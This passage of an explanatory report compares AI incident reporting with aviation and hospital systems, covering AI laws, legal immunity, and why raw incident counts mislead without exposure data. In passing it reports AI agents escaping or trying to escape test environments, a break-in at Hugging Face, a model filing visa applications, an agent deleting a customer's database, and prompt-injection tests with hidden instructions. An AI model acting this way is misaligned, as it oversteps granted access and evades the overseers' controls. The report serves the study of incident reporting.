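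EASA runs a separate confidential channel for allegations of malpractice. This is sensible, because a pilot's report of a mistake needs different treatment from a mechanic's allegation that an employer faked inspections.

### Confidential reports to NASA

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System offers individual pilots and other aviation workers protection in exchange for reports. A pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can send NASA a report with a detachable strip that carries a name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it, which gives the pilot proof of filing and keeps the name out of NASA's database. The FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

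The FAA may still find out about the altitude error from radar and record a violation, but the pilot can show the strip to avoid a fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed the report within ten days, and the FAA had not found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years. Pilots who make a mistake therefore have a selfish reason to report it promptly, which is probably more reliable than an appeal to public spirit.

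Wei and Heim (2025) report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that the system has received more than two million reports. They attribute its success to these guarantees, NASA's lack of regulatory power over airlines, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

The same model was much less successful on the railways. NASA also runs the Federal Railroad Administration's confidential system for reporting close calls, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Having a neutral body receive the reports is evidently not enough. One important difference is that the rail programme depends on companies joining, whereas a pilot can report to NASA without the airline's agreement.

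### Who has to report AI incidents

The table shows who must report under each AI law and what the public can expect to see. It mostly follows Mengesha and colleagues.

| Law | Who has to report | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide or use them | National authorities | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | The AI Office | No duty to publish reports |
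| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The Office of Emergency Services | No duty to publish reports; an anonymised yearly summary goes to the legislature from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The state | No duty to publish reports |

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a mandatory AI-specific system as of May 2026. They may not have counted China, where a 2023 regulation requires generative AI companies to report illegal content to the government, according to Wei and Heim. That duty mainly covers what a model produces, which is quite different from reporting an agent that escapes a test.

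The two European channels also send reports to different authorities, and nobody has a duty to combine the reports. Aviation has a central database for this purpose, and each member state must publish a yearly review of anonymised totals, trends and the action it has taken. A similar rule for AI could let the public see what regulators are learning without identifying every company.

A developer might have to report one incident to the AI Office, California and New York. If each has its own form, the developer will face the duplicate work that American hospitals complained about. The regulators could avoid most of this duplication by agreeing on a core set of fields and accepting the same exported file, as European aviation does. They could still keep their different legal thresholds for reporting.

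People and companies that report AI incidents have weaker legal protection than those that report aviation incidents. EU whistleblower rules cover workers who report breaches of the AI Act, and SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees in certain safety roles who raise concerns about catastrophic dangers. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. But none of these laws appears to stop a regulator from using a company's report as evidence against it, and they have no clear equivalent to aviation's ban on using occurrence information to assign blame.

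### A lawsuit, subpoenas and a promise of alerts

In October 2026, AI companies got another reason to worry about what they write down. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, among other things (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

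On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). State officials said OpenAI had not been required to report the break-in to the state.

Lawsuits and subpoenas can uncover facts that a company would never volunteer, and they can lead to penalties or compensation, but they are a poor way to build a database. The documents arrive long after the event, in whatever form the company kept them, and the agency may not be free to share them. Legal action could also make future records worse. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that expect litigation may deliberately document less, though it is too early to know whether AI companies have reacted this way.

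The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is less demanding. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, promising shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

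Still, alerts may be the easiest thing to share. To fix its faulty device, the hospital needed to know which device it was and what went wrong, but it did not need a national taxonomy. If one developer finds that its agents can escape a widely used test environment, other developers mainly need to know the name and version of the software, how the agents escaped and how to prevent it. The signatories could agree on a one-page alert form long before they agreed on categories. They would also have to set a deadline for sending alerts, because otherwise companies could comply by sending one months later.

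### Proposals for AI reporting institutions

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposed combining three channels: mandatory company reports of certain incidents, voluntary company reports of others, and reports from the public and journalists. Among this year's cases, the Hugging Face break-in would belong in the mandatory channel if legislators set the threshold sensibly. Anthropic could have reported its model's visa applications voluntarily, and a customer who received dangerous advice from a chatbot could use the public channel.

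CSET proposes that the government set minimum requirements for all three, which agencies could adapt to their own sectors. It based this partly on health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and different systems collected data that nobody could compare. It also wants an independent agency to investigate the most significant incidents. American hospitals' experience suggests the minimum should be small. The data will stop being comparable if every agency heavily adapts the requirements, as four of the five PSOs did with the Common Formats.

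Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, to see which designs might suit general-purpose AI. They argue that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, so a government that wants both may need separate systems. It could require companies to report serious harm to a regulator, while a body without enforcement powers collected reports of near misses and promised not to punish anyone for them.

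Their evidence also supports making some reporting mandatory. In one study they cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because the companies became more careful. The wording of the laws mattered a good deal. Where a law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

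Wei and Heim note that 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate each other. A single contact point is one way to limit this problem. People report oil spills and railway accidents to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which passes each report to the right agency. An AI version could send a report of a stolen model to one authority and a report of a discriminatory hiring system to another, so the reporter wouldn't need to know which authority to contact.

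The public channel will need help from companies. In a European survey of consumers who had reported a problem with a product, 81 per cent had told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and only 10 per cent a government agency. AI users will probably also complain to the company whose app they were using. That company may have built its app on another developer's model, so it should be required to pass the complaint on, or at least have an easy way to do so.

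Wei and Heim doubt that NASA's system would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the harms their systems cause are spread over many industries. Unions help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. A close partnership between developers and a government body could also lead to regulatory capture, in which the body ends up serving the industry.

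The bargain would also be different. Pilots mainly worry about losing their licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away. An AI engineer has no such licence and is more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A neutral body can't remove those fears by itself, so the engineer would need employment protection backed by law. Reports would also be harder to anonymise. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a detailed account of an unusual test might identify the team that ran it, much as the circumstances of an incident can identify a pilot at a small airline. The neutral body might have to publish patterns from several reports and keep individual narratives private.

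### Whether immunity would shield negligence

Critics argue that protecting reports would let careless companies escape responsibility. Experts at a patient advocacy organisation told HHS OIG that some hospitals may misuse the privilege by reporting an event to a PSO only to keep patients and families from learning about it. HHS OIG did not establish whether or how often this happens. The concern is greater for AI because the developer often holds nearly all the evidence.

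Supporters can point out that none of the older systems protects everything. The American privilege still lets a patient's lawyer obtain the medical chart. European aviation's protection from penalties and proceedings doesn't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and NASA's immunity doesn't cover accidents or deliberate violations. Protection also seems to encourage reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports, though the figure reflects only what they expected to do.

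This reply is convincing only if the original evidence survives and outsiders can get it. A hospital has to keep a patient's chart whether or not it reports an overdose, but an AI developer may delete its logs within weeks. A fair arrangement for AI would therefore protect the report and the company's own analysis, leave the logs open to regulators and courts, and end the protection if the company destroyed the logs.

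California could probably still have sued OpenAI under such a rule, because the main facts were already public and the state could have demanded the logs. Making the report privileged would have shielded only OpenAI's own explanation of what went wrong.

The case for immunity is strongest for events that outsiders would never notice, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave an internal test. Nobody has been harmed, so the public gives up little by promising not to use the report against the company. Without that promise, the regulator would probably never hear about the attempt. A developer could abuse the arrangement by running repeated reckless tests and reporting each one, but aviation's exception for serious disregard of an obvious risk would deny it immunity.

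## What incident counts can and cannot show

If regulators promised immunity to developers who reported AI agents' failed attempts to escape internal tests, developers would probably report more of them, even if agents were trying to escape less often. An outsider who saw only the totals could easily conclude that agents had become more dangerous.

### Exposure, risk and the chance of a report

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes up how much people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how likely someone is to notice and report the harm. As a rough formula:

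$$C = E \times h \times r$$

Here $C$ is the number of reports, $E$ is exposure, $h$ is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and $r$ is the share of those events that reach the database. Suppose a developer makes its chatbot safer while the number of users grows and journalists take more interest in it:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 250 million | × 2.5 |
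| Harmful conversations per million | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful conversations | 2,000 | 2,500 | × 1.25 |
| Share that someone reports | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Reports | 100 | 200 | × 2 |

Reports doubled even though the risk per conversation halved and the total number of harmful conversations rose by only a quarter. That total matters more to a health service than the risk per conversation, but the number of reports is a poor guide to either.

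The share of AI harms that reaches a public database depends on six steps. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system contributed to it, keep a record and tell somebody. The database's editors then have to find the report, and the event has to meet their definition. If half of the remaining cases pass each step, the database will hold 1.6 per cent of all cases. Raising the pass rate at each step to 56 per cent nearly doubles that share, to 3.1 per cent.

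A change in exposure alone can also change a count substantially. NASA's reporting system for pilots received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 per cent. *Part 135 and Business Operator Low Altitude Events* (Koteskey and Hooey, 2024) attributes the fall to the pandemic's effect on flying, so it is not evidence that flying became 39 per cent safer. Similarly, a rise in AI incidents while AI use is growing quickly may reflect greater use rather than greater risk.

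### How much harm American hospitals miss

To measure what share of events gets reported, researchers need another way of finding the events. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) describes how the US health department's inspector general did this for hospitals. Reviewers went through the medical records of 770 Medicare patients, a nationally representative sample of those who left hospital in October 2018, and found 299 harm events. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured each event, and got answers for 266.

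Hospitals captured 94 of the patient harm events, or 35 per cent, and missed 49 per cent. The inspector general could not tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. If hospitals missed all of those too, the true share of missed events would be 65 per cent.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the missed events to narrow definitions of harm. Staff did not consider the event to be harm in 46 per cent of the missed cases, and in another 18 per cent the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, so a database may be missing some of the worst cases too. Most of the events that hospitals did capture came from reviews of medical records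 or real-time monitoring of patients, so a system that relied only on staff reports would probably have missed more.

Hospitals reported few of the captured events to outside bodies. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94, and they reported five. One of the unreported events was a death that reviewers attributed to a five-day delay in surgery.

The inspector general's earlier work gives an example of counts rising without a rise in risk. In 2012 it found that hospitals had captured about 14 per cent of harm events. The share of Medicare patients who came to harm was 27 per cent in its first national study and 25 per cent in October 2018. If the studies are comparable, hospitals' systems captured about two and a half times as large a share of harm in 2018, while the harm itself had barely changed. Incident totals alone would have made care look much more dangerous than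 before.

### The warnings NASA and NHS England attach to their data

NASA warns users of its data that its voluntary reports are not a random sample. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft at the wrong altitude, but NASA ASRS's *Altitude Deviations* (2008) says these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. Near-collisions might appear more common in one area only because pilots there think more highly of the reporting system. NASA treats its totals as a minimum count of actual events and considers the narratives the most valuable part of its data.

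Even the minimum number of incidents depends on whether a reader counts the reports NASA receives or only those in its database. Under 20 per cent of the reports enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. Most reports are not investigated. FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. It advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends, but considers them very effective for finding hazards.

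NHS England asks anyone who publishes its figures to always call the incidents "recorded". According to its data principles, the totals reflect an organisation's recording culture and do not show whether the organisation is safe or whether a safety measure worked. A hospital with many recorded incidents might be dangerous, or its staff might be unusually willing to admit mistakes. A publicity campaign about an overlooked risk can also raise the count.

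For comparisons over time, NHS England recommends percentages instead of totals. This helps with exposure but not with reporting. If all categories of incident share the same exposure, the share of reports in category $j$ is:

$$s_j = \frac{h_j r_j}{\sum_i h_i r_i}$$

The share of recorded incidents that are serious can be calculated without knowing exposure, but it still depends on how likely staff are to report each kind of incident. Suppose 5 per cent of a hospital's recorded incidents are serious, and busy staff then stop recording half of the harmless ones. The serious share rises to 9.5 per cent, although the same number of patients came to serious harm.

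A large number of reports reduces random variation but does not correct for changes in pilots' willingness to report. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF, 2026) calls the trends in its two largest categories statistically reliable because it receives hundreds of reports a year in each. Overall, the foundation concludes more cautiously that its data can direct attention to risks but cannot yet quantify how much risk has changed.

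### How aviation and medicine get their rates

The simplest correction is to divide reports by flights. EUROCONTROL's *STEADES Analysis* (2014) gives 15.4 safety reports of all kinds per 1,000 flights, including 0.25 for altitude deviations. These rates account for growth in air traffic, but they still depend on how often pilots report, so an airline that persuaded more of its pilots to report would look worse.

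Airlines can avoid this problem by analysing the data that aircraft record automatically. Software can search every recorded flight for an approach that was too fast or a descent that was too steep, whether or not the crew reported it. The number of flights searched is the measure of exposure. This works only for events that the sensors can detect. The data would show that an aircraft left its assigned altitude, but not that the captain had misheard an instruction meant for another aircraft.

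Record review serves the same purpose in medicine, because reviewers start with a known number of patients and check each one's chart for harm. But it is slow. In 2023, hospitals answered the inspector general's questions about patients discharged in 2018, and the results came out in 2025.

NASA also telephoned pilots to ask how many flights and hours they had flown recently and how many times various safety events had happened to them. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the answers on flights and hours were meant to be the denominators for event rates. But a substantial fraction of the answers were implausibly large, and many pilots seem to have rounded to numbers ending in 0 or 5. The questions were also long and vague, according to General Aviation News (2009), and the reviewing committee advised against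 using the survey for rates or trends. AI developers have an advantage here because their servers can count conversations and agent runs without relying on anyone's memory.

### One research site and the Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry has no exposure figures, so Kumar and colleagues report the share of its records that involve realised harm. Their main group is the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involve realised harm.

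The largest source in this group is a single independent research site. None of its 75 records involved realised harm, so excluding them raises the share of cases with realised harm from 24 per cent to 31 per cent (81 of 261). Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent (67 of 166). Neither increase means that the agents are more dangerous. The 24 per cent figure depends heavily on how much a few researchers publish, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly warn against reading it as a failure rate.

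A more tempting mistake is to compare groups within the registry. Realised harm seems to rise steeply with an agent's autonomy:

| Autonomy in the event | Realised harm, main group | Attacks and failures in actual use, main group | Realised harm, full registry, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 7 of 83 records | 42% |
| Acts only with approval | 8% | 2 of 25 records | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 52 of 169 records | 34% |
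| Fully autonomous | 54% | 33 of 59 records | 45% |

Nearly all the records about assistants come from researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, which seldom involve harm, while more than half of the records about fully autonomous systems come from actual use. If every group in the full registry had the same mix of attacks, failures, disclosures and demonstrations, the steep rise would disappear, as the last column shows. The adjusted figures are rough because the second group contains only one or two cases of some kinds. These records can't show whether autonomy makes agents more dangerous, though it may well do so.

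The registry can't show which safeguards work, either. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources don't say how the safeguards performed.

### Twelve records and 100,000 conversations

Mengesha and colleagues tried to recover trends from public data by estimating harm and exposure separately. An analyst first writes a question that specifies the *subject* at risk, the *opportunity* for harm, the *risk event* to count and the *timeframe*. In their main example, the subject is conversations between American users and chatbots, and the opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how often the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them (the risk event) in a calendar year.

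A language model search of the AIID found two matching incidents for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. The model estimated that those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 were individual cases and three were safety tests. The other three were general accounts of a problem, and two of those produced nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. That number is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm, since ChatGPT may have responded well to many of those users.

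The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem, because a count of matching entries would be far too high. It had 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general accounts.

The next step is to estimate total harm and total exposure in each period, using the best evidence available:

1. Read the figure from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings.
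2. Combine partial sources and proxies into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom or the experts can't agree.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. The direction of each trend then determines one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per unit of exposure rising | Harm per unit of exposure falling |
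|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Under the framework, analysts label a trend "unclassifiable" if it is too flat or uncertain to show a clear direction. This option is the framework's best feature because it gives analysts a respectable alternative to publishing a meaningless trend. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams both received this label because attackers don't disclose their failed attempts.

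For the question on self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues used the second kind of evidence. They estimated that weekly American chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's published figures on how often its users discuss suicide, and how often its models respond badly, to all chatbots. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. They classified the trajectory as "mitigating" because the share of bad responses fell from 60 to 33 per cent while exposure tripled. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave that answer a weight of 59 per cent, against 32 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent for "escalating".

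The finding that chatbots became safer rests on OpenAI's figures for its own models, extended to competitors that had published nothing comparable. The analysis multiplied the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad responses to calculate harm, then divided by the same number of conversations to get the risk. The number of users mostly cancels out, leaving an average of OpenAI's figures. The finding may be right, but the other data do little to confirm it.

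The framework has other limits, most of which Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. It compares two periods, so it can miss a sharp rise that reverses within a year. Biases cancel out only if they stay constant, which is a strong assumption when press interest is changing. The label also does not indicate scale, and "mitigating" here describes a year with about 1.6 million more bad responses than the year before. Anyone who publishes the trajectory should print the estimates beside it.

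### What a collection can do without rates

A single report can be enough to get a hazard fixed. After one NASA alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 7,436 alert messages between 1976 and 2023, none of which needed an estimate of how often the problem occurred.

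Several reports together can reveal a new type of failure. In NASA's set of 50 recent altitude deviations, at least four crews described the same problem. When they changed the runway or arrival route in the flight computer, it dropped altitude limits they were relying on. Those reports can't show how common the problem is, but a manufacturer can use them to reproduce it, and an airline can use them to warn its pilots.

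AI incidents can likewise supply cases for tests and show what existing tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 tests that combine 17 user tools with 62 attacks. In each test, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. By their mapping, the suite covers three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

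Every InjecAgent test has an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures without one, and 87 of those involved realised harm. The Replit database deletion is an example. An agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still delete a customer's database during an ordinary task. InjecAgent was designed to test one kind of attack, so a developer that relied on it alone would miss a documented way for agents to cause harm. Kumar and colleagues suggest tests that vary an agent's workload, permissions and starting conditions, without any malicious text.

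Using the registry to choose which failures to test for is much sounder than comparing its percentages, because one well-documented case proves that a failure can happen. But the number of records shouldn't determine how many tests to write for each failure, since it partly reflects what researchers like to publish.

### The exposure figures developers would need to publish

Self-driving cars show that AI rates are possible. American companies have to file crash reports, and Waymo has published the distance its cars have driven without a human driver, which passed 200 million miles by February 2026. For chatbots and agents, outsiders would need figures like these for every model version, at least once a quarter:

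| Figure | Rate it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Users and conversations, by country and broad age group | Harmful responses per million conversations |
| Conversations on high-risk topics such as self-harm, and how the developer identifies them | Bad responses per 1,000 such conversations |
| Agent runs and the actions taken in them, by level of access and whether a person approved them | Unauthorised actions per million runs with access to live systems |
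| Internal runs, including safety tests | Escapes per 1,000 test runs |

If developers consider some of these numbers commercially sensitive, they could give regulators the exact figures and publish ranges. The European Commission would have needed the last two rows to interpret the incident counts it requested from OpenAI and Anthropic, because ten incidents in a million agent runs is a thousand times the rate of ten in a billion.

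Even with exposure figures, the share of incidents that get reported would still be unknown. An outside auditor could estimate it by drawing a random sample of agent runs, looking for incidents in the logs, and checking how many the developer had already recorded. The inspector general took the same approach in hospitals. If the auditor found 20 unauthorised actions and the developer had recorded eight of them, the developer's system would be capturing about 40 per cent.

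Random samples work badly for very rare events. If an auditor reads the logs of $n$ runs and finds no incidents, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. A clean sample of 10,000 runs would be compatible with 3 incidents per 10,000 runs, or 30,000 in 100 million. For failures that rare, the developer would have to search all its logs with automated monitors. It would also have to publish how many deliberately planted examples the monitors missed. Otherwise readers could not estimate how many incidents the count left out, which is also the problem with counts of voluntary reports.
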